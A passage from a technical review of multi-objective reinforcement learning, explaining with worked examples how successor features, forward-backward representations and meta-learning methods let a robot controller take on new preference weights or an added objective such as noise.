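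Training resembles ordinary classification. The network learns from past episodes to predict which action the agent took, given the state and the return that followed. To find better behaviour, the agent picks an undominated return from its records, raises it slightly on one objective, and tries to reach the new target.

On a version of the treasure-hunting grid where weighted sums miss most of the front, this method found all ten optimal outcomes in its best run. A competing method that trained separate policies for different weights found only the two extremes, yet its average hypervolume was less than 2 per cent lower, so methods with similar hypervolumes can differ greatly in how much of the front they find. Reymond and colleagues also tested up to nine objectives in an artificial maze. Their network handled only discrete actions, such as turning left or right, and the user has to know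 roughly which returns are achievable. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) applied the approach to public health decisions. On the moon-landing task, the method beat envelope Q-learning but reached only about two thirds of the hypervolume of GPI-LS.

### Whether the weights really steer the policy

A policy can do well on standard measures even if its weights don't affect its behavior. Expected utility is calculated from the best outcome in a set for each user, whether or not that user's weights would produce it. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compares a conditioned policy with policies that receive no weights. In a team battle game, the best unconditioned policy had an expected utility of 2.31, and the conditioned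 one had 1.69.

They propose ranking the runs by the weight on one objective and checking whether the returns on that objective come out in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and a negative one means that raising the weight tends to lower the return. In Tetris, all three objectives had correlations between 0.70 and 0.87. When de las Heras Molins and colleagues switched the weights mid-game to reward only rotation, the agent soon began rotating pieces much more often. But one objective in Snake had a correlation of −0.66, and one in the battle game had 0.06. A delivery robot with similar faults might use more power when the operator raised the weight on battery, or might not react at all.

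Training shortcuts can also narrow the range of weights a policy serves. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels stored steps with the trade-off the agent achieved, as if the user had asked for it. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea in 36 combinations of algorithm and environment. Relabeling made results worse in 19 and better in one. A hopping robot that falls over at once has achieved some ratio of speed to energy use, but that ratio has little to do with the one the user requested, and many such labels concentrate training on a narrow range of weights. Blending one part of the achieved weights with three parts of the requested ones brought 16 of the 19 back to normal. Envelope Q-learning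 and PD-MORL relabel with random weights instead, so this result is not evidence against them.

Bonin and colleagues also found a fault in the usual formula, which sets negative returns to zero before turning them into weights. If noise enters as a penalty, its return is never positive, so its weight in the relabelled steps would always be zero.

### Adding an objective to a fixed network

Basaklar and colleagues motivate PD-MORL by pointing out that objectives change in real use, but their network adapts only to new weights.

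Suppose the robot has five actions and its state consists of ten numbers. With two objectives, an envelope network needs 12 inputs and 10 outputs. Adding a noise objective raises these to 13 and 15. Yang and colleagues also make the width of each hidden layer a multiple of the number of inputs, so the first hidden layer would grow from 192 units to 208, and every layer's shape would change.

An engineer could attach the missing parts and set all the new connections to zero. Raising the noise weight would not make the robot quieter, because every action would have a noise value of zero. It might even make the driving worse, because the old network was trained only on speed and battery weights that sum to one. In a request for (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), those two weights sum to 0.5.

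Suppose the worked update includes noise, with weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) on speed, battery and noise. Suppose also that the driving represented by (2, 2) would incur a noise penalty of 1, and the driving represented by (6, 1) a penalty of 8. The scores are then 1.4 and 1.2, so the update should now choose (2, 2). But the network has no estimate of either penalty, because it never received a noise reward and its replay buffer contains only rewards for speed and battery.

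Rescoring the robot's logs for noise could supply the missing rewards. A Pareto-conditioned network would need the same rescoring, because its requests and stored returns both have one entry per objective. Methods that grow the network add the missing inputs and outputs, then train them. MORL-FB tries to avoid a fixed list of objectives by building on representations learned without rewards.

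## Representations that accept a new reward without retraining

An agent could learn to predict the results of its behavior, such as its total speed, power use or time in each room, instead of learning one value for each training objective. A new reward then only has to specify how much each result is worth. Most tests of this idea cover new weights, or new coefficients on features that the researchers chose in advance. A few use rewards that were absent from training, and one of these adds objectives to a trained controller for a hopping robot.

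### Successor features

If φ stands for the features of a step, such as speed and power use, the successor features of taking action a in state s and then following policy π are their expected discounted totals:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

For a reward r = w · φ, the policy's value is then

Q^π(s, a) = w · ψ^π(s, a)

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, used this equation to build a method for reusing old policies. The environment's dynamics affect only ψ, and the reward affects only w. If the coefficients of a new reward are unknown, the agent can estimate them by ordinary regression from example steps and their rewards.

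Each component of ψ obeys the same recursion as a value function, with a feature in place of the reward, so standard reinforcement learning methods can learn it. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* that the training rewards can serve as the features. ψ is then a list of ordinary values, one per reward, so an envelope network trained on speed and battery already computes successor features. Mertens and colleagues point out that the two frameworks are equivalent for users whose preferences are weighted sums.

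### Combining stored policies

Suppose the robot has stored two policies, one fast and one frugal, and is in a state where it can either accelerate or coast. The operator now adds noise as an objective. Noise at each step happens to equal 0.4 times speed plus 0.8 times power use, and the operator puts half the weight on speed and half on low noise. The new reward is

0.5 × speed − 0.5 × (0.4 × speed + 0.8 × power) = 0.3 × speed − 0.4 × power

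so the coefficients are 0.3 and −0.4. The robot can score both policies immediately:

| Action now | Policy afterwards | Total speed | Total power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Fast | 10 | 8 | −0.2 |
| Coast | Fast | 8 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Accelerate | Frugal | 7 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Coast | Frugal | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |

Followed alone, the fast policy would accelerate and score −0.2, while the frugal policy would coast and score 0.4. Generalised policy improvement takes the action with the highest score under any stored policy. Here that action is accelerating, which scores 0.5 if the robot follows the frugal policy afterwards. Neither stored policy would accelerate and then drive frugally. The robot repeats the search in the next state, so it may score more than 0.5.

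Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact totals, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy from any state. If the value estimates are off by up to ε, it can fall short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The best possible policy may still be much better than any stored one. A second theorem bounds how far the combined policy falls short of the best possible policy. This bound grows with the distance between the new coefficients and the nearest ones for which the agent has already learned a policy.

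In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal and picked up objects of three classes on the way. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, which created a new task by changing only the coefficients. Over 250 tasks, the agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of one that reused its old policies without them. In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach four targets also improved at reaching eight others it had never trained on. However, the features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the researchers had to know the later objectives when they chose the features.

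### Why "avoid room 3" is harder

Suppose the operator wants the robot to stay out of room 3 and sets a reward of −1 for each step inside it and 0 elsewhere. As with the sleeping patients, the features do not record what the reward depends on, which here is the robot's location. A step in room 3 and a corridor step at the same speed and power use therefore get the same predicted reward. The best compromise is −0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for both steps.

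The 2018 paper by Barreto and colleagues extends the guarantee to rewards that the features cannot express. The loss relative to the best policy is at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) × (‖r − r_i‖ + min_j ‖r_i − r_j‖ + ε)

where r is the true reward, r_i is an expressible approximation to it, and the r_j are the rewards behind the stored policies. The bars stand for the largest difference at any step. They conclude that performance should degrade gracefully as the new reward moves away from the features. That is plausible for a noise reward that is almost a weighted sum of speed and power. For room 3, the first term alone contributes 2 × 0.5 / (1 − γ) = 1 / (1 − γ), which is the full penalty for sitting in the room for ever, so the guarantee is empty.

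An engineer could add a feature that records whether the robot is in room 3, but the agent would then have to learn how much time each stored policy spends there. Mertens and colleagues note that a separate feature for every state can express any reward that depends on the state, but this would require ten thousand totals per action for a modest floor plan. A penalty for each step above a certain loudness can be a feature, because it adds up step by step. However, no weighted sum of features can represent a cap on the whole night's noise, because the cap is a non-linear rule about the final total.

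### Forward-backward representations

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) train an agent to find features and a family of policies before it receives any reward, so an engineer doesn't have to supply the features. Their method starts from occupancy, M(s, a, s′, a′), which is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a′ in state s′ after starting with action a in state s. The value of taking a in s is the sum, over all s′ and a′, of M(s, a, s′, a′) times the reward for taking a′ in s′. With ten thousand states and five actions, though, a table of M for a single policy would have 2.5 billion entries.

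A forward-backward representation compresses this table into two networks, F and B, each of which outputs d numbers:

M(s, a, s′, a′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) × ρ(s′, a′)

Here ρ is the share of the training data that comes from the pair (s′, a′), and z is a list of d numbers that identifies the policy. Roughly, F describes where the robot is heading and B describes the places it could reach. Multiplying by the reward and summing over destinations gives

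Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z, where z is the average of B(s′, a′) × r(s′, a′) over stored transitions

The agent takes the action with the highest Q, so the list z both describes the reward and selects a policy for it. If F and B fit the occupancies exactly, that policy is optimal because it always takes the best action according to its own true values.

Training uses no rewards. The algorithm draws a random z, a batch of recorded steps and a separate batch of destinations. It then adjusts F and B so that the visits predicted from each step equal the current visit plus γ times the visits predicted from the next step. It can reuse the same recorded steps for any number of values of z.

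This can handle room 3, provided the robot's state includes its position. If the goal is a particular delivery point, the operator can set z to B for that point minus λ times the sum of B over the forbidden pairs, where λ controls how strongly the robot avoids them. Nobody needs to have anticipated room 3 during training. However, Touati and Ollivier observed that the representation blurs rewards locally but preserves long-range behaviour, so the robot might be less precise about the doorway than about the room.

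Averaging a reward into d numbers loses information. Suppose d is 1 and four stored steps have B values of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Noise penalties of 0, 0, −4 and −4 give z = (0 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2. But penalties of 0, −4, 0 and −4 give z = (0 − 4 + 0 + 4)/4 = 0, and the robot ignores the noise. More dimensions make this less likely. Touati and Ollivier handled navigation tasks with about 100 dimensions. They also suggest training B only on the part of the state that future rewards will probably depend on, such as position, so that the agent can later accept any reward that is a function of position.

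*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions, which would be 50,000 for the hospital. For any representation with fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted optimal values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. So a forward-backward agent also has rewards it cannot express, and they are harder to recognise than with hand-made features because B has no labels such as "speed" or "room".

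Training is a separate difficulty because F depends on the policy, which in turn depends on F. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual proof of convergence fails for this loop. Their alternative learns F and B for the fixed policy that gathered the data, then improves on that policy once. Although less ambitious, this method raised zero-shot performance by 24 per cent on average across ten simulated domains. Some of the original method's weakness is therefore probably due to unstable training rather than the size of d.

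In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022), forward-backward agents trained on a good set of recorded experience reached 85 per cent of the performance of agents trained on the task's own reward. The test rewards were absent from training, so this result is more relevant to an added objective than tests of new weights are. Successor features performed well with one kind of learned feature but inconsistently with several others.

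### MORL-FB

MORL-FB, which Chen and colleagues developed from their reward-free viewpoint, applies forward-backward representations to several objectives. For preference weights λ, the agent computes z from the weighted reward λ · r and acts on it. The original forward-backward method did poorly at this because it draws its training values of z from a d-dimensional normal distribution, and few of them resemble the z of any weighted mix of the actual objectives. The agent therefore spends most of its training on policies that no user will request, and seldom visits the states that matter for policies that users will request.

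Preference-guided exploration instead draws random weights, takes a batch of stored steps, and averages B times the weighted reward over that batch to get z. The agent then drives with this z for an episode. Because each batch is a sample, the same weights give a slightly different z each time. Chen and colleagues consider this variation useful because it trains the agent both on the rewards users will ask for and on similar ones.

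The auxiliary Q loss adds ordinary value learning by pushing F(s, a, z) · z towards the observed weighted reward plus the discounted value of the next step. The original method had a similar term, but it lacked real rewards and used a substitute computed from B and z. On a simulated four-legged robot with three objectives, the full method had an average weighted return of 3,430. The return fell to 1,230 without preference-guided exploration and to −1,010 without the Q loss.

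Chen and colleagues compared MORL-FB with ten other methods, giving each 3 million steps. Of those ten, GPI-LS and Q-Pensieve had the highest average weighted return. Q-Pensieve is a preference-conditioned method that reuses earlier snapshots of its own value network.

| Simulated robot | Objectives | Original forward-backward | Best other method | MORL-FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 1,260 | 6,850 (Q-Pensieve) | 7,690 |
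| Walker | 2 | 290 | 1,920 (GPI-LS) | 1,870 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 244 | 451 (Q-Pensieve) | 813 |
| Hopper | 3 | 10 | 1,820 (Q-Pensieve) | 2,360 |
| Ant | 3 | 10 | 1,810 (Q-Pensieve) | 3,430 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 550 | 720 (GPI-LS) | 1,110 |

MORL-FB also had the largest hypervolume on every task except Hopper. The comparison left out PD-MORL's preliminary training on single objectives, which needs extra data. With that training, PD-MORL overtook MORL-FB on Ant, at 3,590. In another test, the agents trained only on weight vectors for each objective alone and for an equal mix. On Ant, MORL-FB dropped to 3,110 and Q-Pensieve to 490. All these results concern new weights on objectives present in training.

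### One more column for an added objective

Chen and colleagues observe that the weights can be moved outside the average, so that

z = Hλ, where H is the average of B(s, a) r(s, a)ᵀ over stored transitions

H has one column for each objective, and each column is the average of B times that objective's reward. An added objective should therefore need only one more column. To add a noise penalty, for example, the operator labels the stored steps with the penalty, averages B times the penalty, and appends the result to H. The networks keep their shape because their inputs include the fixed-length z rather than the list of weights. This is an inference from the equation, but Chen and colleagues tested the ability it implies.

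MORL-FB was trained on a hopping robot with two objectives, forward speed and low energy use, and then tested with jumping high as a third objective, without further training. Its return, averaged over different weightings of the three objectives, was 1,770, compared with 20 for the original forward-backward method. That is about three quarters of the 2,360 achieved by training on all three objectives from the start. With upward speed as a fourth objective, its return was 1,590.

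This is the most direct evidence in this section for adding an objective to a trained agent, but it is less conclusive than it seems from the scores. The average still includes forward speed and energy use, so an agent that ignored height might also have scored well. The only baseline had already failed on the original objectives, and there is no result for a controller that keeps its old behaviour. A hopping robot also leaves the ground during ordinary training, so its stored data contain plenty of jumps, whereas the logs of a hurried delivery robot may contain few quiet stretches.

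The new column can also produce a z unlike most of those F trained on. Suppose z has three numbers, the speed column is (2, 0, 1) and the battery column is (0, 2, 1). In every mix of these two, the third number is half the sum of the first two. If the noise column is (−1, 0, 2), weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) give z = (0.6, 0.8, 1.2), but the old pattern would make the third number 0.7. F trained on vectors that departed from this pattern only through the variation that small batches introduced, so it has little basis for predicting behaviour at the new z. The Q loss does not help, because it used only speed and battery rewards. The two changes that made MORL-FB strong on known objectives may therefore make it weaker on an objective very different from them.

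Most of the experiments used a version of B that depends only on the state. If hard acceleration causes noise and the state does not show the acceleration, this version cannot distinguish a loud action from a quiet one. The version that also takes the action as input did slightly better on several tasks.

### How much data, and from where

Wang's bound on the data needed to serve every weighting of m objectives depends on m only through the factor min{S, log(em)}, where S is the number of states. Going from 2 objectives to 20 multiplies that factor by about 2.4, unless S is very small. Earlier bounds in the same setting grew in proportion to m, so the same increase would have required ten times as much data.

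The bound assumes that the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and that users' preferences are weighted sums. The procedure that achieves it queries a simulator equally often for every state-action pair. Since this sampling does not depend on the rewards, the result should extend to an objective added later, provided the dataset was large enough for the final number of objectives and the new one was chosen without looking at the data. That extension is an inference. If the choice depends on the data, only Wang's guarantee for arbitrary rewards applies, and it requires more samples.

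A deployed robot does not sample its actions uniformly. If braking early is one of five actions, uniform sampling would make it 20 per cent of the data. A robot trained for speed might brake early in only 1 per cent of its steps, and would then need 20 times as many steps to collect the same number of examples. If it never brakes early in some corridor, its log will contain no examples of what happens when it does, however long the log gets. Relabelling the data with a new reward can't fill that gap, because it changes the rewards of recorded steps without adding any steps.

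Forward-backward methods train F and B on recorded transitions to learn where actions lead, and they compute z as an average over the same distribution, so places the robot rarely visits have little influence on z. Touati and Ollivier therefore assume a good exploration strategy, and Chen and colleagues name exploration as a key limitation of MORL-FB. Preference-guided exploration concentrates the data on states that matter for speed and battery, which is efficient for those objectives but not for a different one the operator adds later.

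If the immediate policy is not good enough, further training can start from it. Touati and Ollivier propose adding a correction to F · z that starts at zero and is learned from the new reward, although their experiments did not need it. Zheng and colleagues found that the policies from their one-step version were an efficient starting point. Neither method prepares the network for these later updates, whereas a meta-policy is trained so that a few of them are enough.

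## Training a starting policy that adapts in a few updates

A policy that performs its current task well may still be slow to learn another. Two sets of network parameters might drive the hospital robot equally well, yet one might need thousands of updates before the robot drives quietly, and the other only a few. Ordinary training does not distinguish between them, but meta-learning does, because it uses whole tasks as training examples and evaluates a set of parameters by how well the agent performs after a short period of learning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes these tasks as distinct but related. The way they are related determines what the agent can later learn quickly.

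Tasks in multi-objective work mostly differ in the preference weights they put on the same rewards, so the evidence is about adapting to new weights. Some single-objective experiments change the reward itself, usually within one narrow family of reward functions.

### The two loops of MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the standard method, known as MAML. Let L_i(θ) be the loss on task i of a policy with parameters θ. In reinforcement learning, this is the expected return with its sign flipped. The inner loop takes one gradient step, or a few, on that task:

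θ_i′ = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

The outer loop then adjusts the shared starting point:

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σ_i L_i(θ_i′)

Here α and β are step sizes. The outer loop computes the loss at the adapted parameters θ_i′ but updates the initial parameters θ.

In each round of training, the robot would first use the meta-policy to make some deliveries on each task. The algorithm computes an updated copy of the policy for each task, and the robot makes new deliveries with each copy. The algorithm then shifts the meta-policy in the direction that would have made the copies better. Once the robot is in use, only the inner loop runs. Each update needs a new batch of deliveries because the old ones came from a policy the robot no longer follows.

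Since θ_i′ itself depends on θ, the chain rule gives

∇_θ L_i(θ_i′) = (I − α H_i) ∇L_i(θ_i′)

where I is the identity matrix and H_i contains the second derivatives of the loss at θ. Second derivatives are expensive, so first-order MAML simply leaves out H_i. Finn and colleagues compared the two on recognising new classes of image from one example each. The full method was right 48.7 per cent of the time and the shortcut 48.1 per cent, and the shortcut made the network computation about a third faster.

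### A toy case

Suppose a policy has a single parameter, and the loss is half the squared distance to a target c, so L(θ) = ½(θ − c)². The training targets are −1 and +1, and the step size α is 0.5. The gradient is θ − c, so one step covers half the distance to the target and leaves a loss of (θ − c)²/8. Over the two training tasks, the total is

((θ + 1)² + (θ − 1)²)/8 = (θ² + 1)/4

which is smallest at θ = 0. MAML therefore learns to start at 0.

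If a new target appears at 0.5, one step from the learned start takes the policy to 0.25 and leaves a loss of 0.03. If the new target is at 5, one step reaches 2.5 and leaves a loss of 3.1, whereas one step from an arbitrary start at 4 would reach 4.5 and leave a loss of 0.13. The policy can still approach 5 from the learned start, because each step halves the remaining distance, but it needs five steps to bring the loss below the level it reached in one step towards 0.5.

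Ordinary joint training, which minimises the total loss before any adaptation, would also start at 0 here. The two methods give different starting points if the loss for the target at +1 is twice as steep, (θ − 1)². One step then lands exactly on +1 from any starting point, so MAML can start at −1, which already solves the other task. Joint training would start at 1/3, and one step towards −1 would leave a loss of 0.22. A MAML start may therefore be very bad at a task before adaptation if a single update is enough to fix it.

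### Reptile and the strength of joint training

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method called Reptile. It trains a copy of the policy on one task for k steps, which gives parameters θ̃, and then moves the start part of the way towards them:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

Reptile needs no second derivatives and no separate batch of data for the outer loop. With one inner step (k = 1), it is the same as joint training, so it would also settle at 1/3 in the uneven toy case. With more steps, its starting point moves towards 0, the midpoint between the two targets. This fits an informal argument by Nichol and colleagues that Reptile moves towards a point close to the solutions of all the tasks.

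"On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms" expands the updates of MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile in powers of the step size. All three contain a term that amounts to joint training and a term that makes gradients from different batches of the same task point in similar directions. For the robot, an update computed from Monday's deliveries would then also improve Tuesday's. The alignment term is largest relative to the joint-training term in MAML and smallest in Reptile. The expansion holds only when the inner loop makes small changes.

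Reptile did about as well as MAML on image classification, but Nichol and colleagues reported negative results in reinforcement learning, where joint training was already a strong baseline. Finn and colleagues had found joint training weak on simulated robots that had to run at a given speed or in a given direction, where starting from a jointly trained policy was sometimes worse than starting from random parameters. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. If half the tasks reward running forwards and half reward running backwards, the rewards cancel out and the policy learns little from joint training.

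Preference weights average to a single weighting instead of cancelling in this way. A fixed policy's weighted return, averaged over many weightings, is its return at the average weights. Joint training on random weightings of speed and battery therefore amounts to training one ordinary policy for equal weights. To make a convincing case for meta-learning over preference weights, researchers would have to show that its starting policy adapts faster than this ordinary policy.

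### Adapting without gradient steps

In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), the agent makes no gradient updates once it is in use. It is a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. At every step, the network receives the state of the environment, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when a new task begins.

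The outer loop is ordinary reinforcement learning that maximizes the total reward from all the episodes of a task. To score well, the network has to use early rewards to identify the task. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and all adaptation takes place in the hidden state.

Duan and colleagues tested this on problems with 10 states and 5 actions, with transition probabilities and average rewards drawn at random for each problem. Over 10 episodes, the learned agent collected a total reward of 156, while the best of several hand-designed algorithms collected 150. Over 100 episodes, one of those algorithms collected 1,974 and the learned agent collected 1,914. Duan and colleagues think the learned agent did well in short runs because it stopped exploring sooner.

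The two approaches fail differently on unfamiliar tasks. Beck and colleagues point out that MAML's inner loop is a general learning algorithm, so in principle it can keep improving on any task, as the toy policy does on its way to 5. An RL² agent can only react in ways its network learned during training. If it had trained on weightings of speed and battery, and the operator then subtracted a noise penalty from its reward, its hidden state would probably settle on some weighting of speed and battery, because nothing else could have explained a low reward during training.

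MAML has its own weakness here. If the robot never coasts past a ward during a batch of deliveries, that batch contains no evidence that coasting is quieter, just as with old driving logs.

### Meta-learning over preference weights

Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to treat different preference weights as the tasks. Their method has three phases:

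1. **Adaptation.** The meta-policy gathers episodes, and the algorithm draws random weight vectors. Each weight vector gets its own copy of the meta-policy and one update. The episodes record a reward for every objective, so the same episodes serve all the weightings.
2. **Meta-policy training.** Each copy gathers new episodes, and the algorithm uses them all to update the meta-policy, as in first-order MAML. It then returns to the adaptation phase and repeats both until training ends.
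3. **Fine-tuning.** For each weighting that a user wants, a fresh copy of the meta-policy trains for some further iterations.

Unlike a preference-conditioned policy, the outcome is a separate network for each weighting.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, with 30 weight vectors per task. The baseline used the same kind of training but started every policy from random parameters.

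| Task | Objectives | Hypervolume from the meta-policy | Hypervolume from random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 3 | 9.95 | 13.82 |
| LunarLander | 4 | 453 | 422 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 3.94 × 10⁶ | 3.64 × 10⁶ |
| Ant | 5 | 10.4 × 10⁴ | 8.62 × 10⁴ |
| Humanoid | 5 | 9.61 × 10⁶ | 8.78 × 10⁴ |

The baseline won on Reacher by 39 per cent, although the text describes its advantage on simple tasks as slight at most. The Humanoid row probably contains a misprint, because its exponents imply a hundredfold improvement while the text gives almost 10 per cent. With equal exponents, 9.61 against 8.78 would give roughly that figure. The paper also defines the reference point for the hypervolume as the best value found on each objective. The reference point is usually a poor one, and if it were the best, a larger volume would not mean a better front. A comparison that doesn't use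 the hypervolume supports the same overall conclusion. For individual weight vectors, policies that started from the meta-policy more often had the higher weighted return, especially on the harder tasks.

The saving in training was modest. For Humanoid, the baseline trained 30 policies for 4,000 iterations each, or 120,000 in total. The meta-policy needed 690 updates, each using five times the data of an ordinary one, and fine-tuning took 70 iterations per policy. Chen and colleagues calculate the cost of matching the baseline as

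(690 × 5 + 70) × 30 ≈ 100,000

and report the improvement of almost 10 per cent after 30,000 more.

Training the meta-policy took all but 2,100 of those 100,000 iterations. Each further weighting should take about 70 iterations instead of 4,000. On these figures, meta-training requires fewer total iterations than training from scratch from the 27th weighting onwards, so a user who wanted only ten policies would do better to train them from scratch. The method therefore makes most sense for an agent whose weights will change often.

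Chen and colleagues explain the gain on Humanoid with the case where saving energy has the largest weight. A policy that starts from random parameters then tends to learn to fall over, which uses very little energy. The meta-policy can already walk, so fine-tuning instead produces a gait that uses little energy. Sony's robot dog similarly stood still unless its noise penalties were introduced gradually. A competent starting policy might therefore help with an added objective, even one that meta-training never included. But any policy that can walk would have this advantage. Chen and colleagues did not compare the meta-policy with an ordinary policy trained for equal weights as a starting point, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from meta-learning.

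The paper tests only new weightings of old objectives, though it calls each new weighting an "unseen objective". It also warns that fast adaptation requires the new objective to be close enough to those used in training. The design suits added objectives well in one respect, because the policy network does not take the weights as input and so would keep its shape. Only the value network, which has one output per objective, would need another output.

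### Several weightings of the same task

*MIRACL* (Rachman, Tingey and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to simulated supply chains, where an agent decides how much each factory makes and how much each route carries. The three objectives are high profit, low emissions and equal service for all retailers. The tasks differ in costs, prices and demand as well as in preference weights. Rachman and colleagues say that Chen and colleagues' method draws a task and a weighting together each time, so successive updates can differ in both. MIRACL instead picks one supply chain, trains on it with ten weightings of the objectives, and then moves to another.

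Rachman and colleagues argue that this makes the updates less noisy. The meta-policy's gradient varies with both the weights and the tasks. If K weightings share one task, averaging their gradients divides the variance due to the weights by K. They offer this as an intuition and did not measure the variance.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because averaging K independent pairs of task and weighting divides both sources of variance by K, while MIRACL divides only the variance due to the weightings. Suppose the weightings contribute a variance of 4 and the tasks 1. Averaging ten independent pairs then gives a variance of (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5, while averaging ten weightings of one task gives 4/10 + 1 = 1.4. The difference would be small if the tasks were nearly alike, and here they were quite similar, with demand, costs and prices varying only between 90 and 110 per cent of their set values.

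MIRACL also chooses its weights more deliberately. It keeps an archive of undominated results and compares each new policy with its nearest neighbour there. Where the policy does at least as well as its neighbour on an objective, the algorithm multiplies that weight by 1.05, and otherwise it divides by 1.05. It then rescales the weights to sum to one, and it repeats the adjustment ten times. Suppose a delivery robot's policy scores (0.8, 0.3) on speed and battery, and the nearest archived result is (0.7, 0.4). Weights of (0.5, 0.5) become (0.73, 0.27), which pushes the next policy further towards speed and away from the result already in the archive. (Prediction-guided methods instead choose the weights that they expect to improve the front most.)

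MIRACL's hypervolume was about 10 per cent higher than the baselines' on the simple supply chain, which has 7 sites, and about 6 per cent higher on the moderate one, which has 13. Fine-tuning took 5,000 and 15,000 steps respectively, while MORL/D, a baseline that trains policies for different weightings from scratch, used 500,000. On the hardest supply chain, with 24 sites, MIRACL's hypervolume was roughly 20 per cent below MORL/D's, though with ten runs per method the difference was not statistically significant. Rachman and colleagues suspect that a short period of fine-tuning is not enough for such a complex problem. The time saved also fell, from 70 minutes on the simplest supply chain (14 against 84) to 34 minutes on the hardest (77 against 111).

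MIRACL's hypervolume was 6, 8 and 13 per cent higher than that of Chen and colleagues' method on the three supply chains. However, this version of MIRACL adjusted the weights again after fine-tuning and then trained the policies a little longer. When Rachman and colleagues adjusted the weights only during meta-training, the gains were 2.9, 1.7 and 0.4 per cent, and none was statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the extra adjustment and training after fine-tuning, and little from a better starting policy.

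MIRACL also did better on a hopping robot, with a hypervolume of 0.111 against 0.076, and tied on a small resource-gathering game. All these tests used a fixed list of objectives, with new weights and small changes in the environment.

### What the training tasks must contain

If the toy policy has a second parameter and the training targets are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the learned start is (0, 0). For a new target at (0.5, 5), one step leaves a loss of 0.03 from the first parameter and 3.1 from the second. Adding hundreds of training targets spread evenly along the line between the original two would change neither the start nor this result, because none of them requires the second parameter to move. Sampling more weightings of speed and battery has the same limitation, because the robot still never has to respond to a reward for quietness.

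Finn and colleagues' experiments go further, because the reward function itself changes. In one of them, an agent moves around a square, and its reward is the negative squared distance from its position x to a hidden goal g:

−‖x − g‖² = −‖x‖² + 2g·x − ‖g‖²

A new goal changes only the coefficients on x and the constant term, so the experiment covers new rewards that a few fixed features can express. In other experiments, a simulated cheetah learns to match a target speed between 0 and 2, and a four-legged robot learns to match one between 0 and 3. The policies in these tests improved clearly after a single update, typically with 20 episodes of data. However, all the rewards in each test belonged to the same family, so the tests covered a new goal or speed but not a new kind of objective, such as a penalty on loud footsteps.

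Sampling whole reward functions could remove that restriction. In their random problems, Duan and colleagues drew an independent average reward for each of the 50 state-action pairs, so any objective that depends only on the state and action is a possible training task. Their agent had ten episodes of ten steps, enough to visit each pair twice on average. The hospital has 50,000 pairs, so the same coverage would take 100,000 steps. The agent couldn't reduce this by using the noise in one corridor to predict the noise in the next, because the rewards would be independent.

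Fast adaptation needs rewards that have something in common. The toy case also shows this if MAML learns the step size along with the starting policy, as Finn and colleagues allow. With a step size of 1, the policy reaches any target in a single step, even the one at 5, because all the losses have the same shape. Fast adaptation then depends on whether a new target's loss responds to an update as the training losses did, rather than on the target's distance from the training targets.

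A robot's makers could compromise by sampling reward functions that are varied but structured. Some training tasks might penalise speeds above a random limit in a random set of rooms at random hours, while others penalise motor current or jolts at the wheels. Some objectives added during deployment might then be familiar. For example, a request to drive quietly past sleeping patients would resemble many earlier penalties, even if nobody had listed noise as an objective. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Rachman and colleagues tested anything like this.

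Beck and colleagues likewise recommend training tasks that are diverse but share a clear structure, and they criticise the usual practice of varying only a few parameters. The most ambitious example they list is the collection of games used to train DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which contains more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz trace the research from MAML and RL² to that system.

However, Beck and colleagues describe a theoretical bound on the number of training tasks needed that grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the tasks can vary. If ten settings were enough to cover one kind of variation, two kinds would need 100 tasks and six would need a million. Preference weights on three objectives vary in only two independent ways, which helps explain why researchers can cover them with a few dozen samples.

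With a fixed step size, training on a wider range of tasks also makes the start worse for the original tasks. In the one-parameter case, training on the targets −1, +1 and 5 instead of only −1 and +1 moves the learned start to 5/3. The loss after one step towards 5 falls from 3.1 to 1.4, but the loss after one step towards −1 rises from 0.13 to 0.89.

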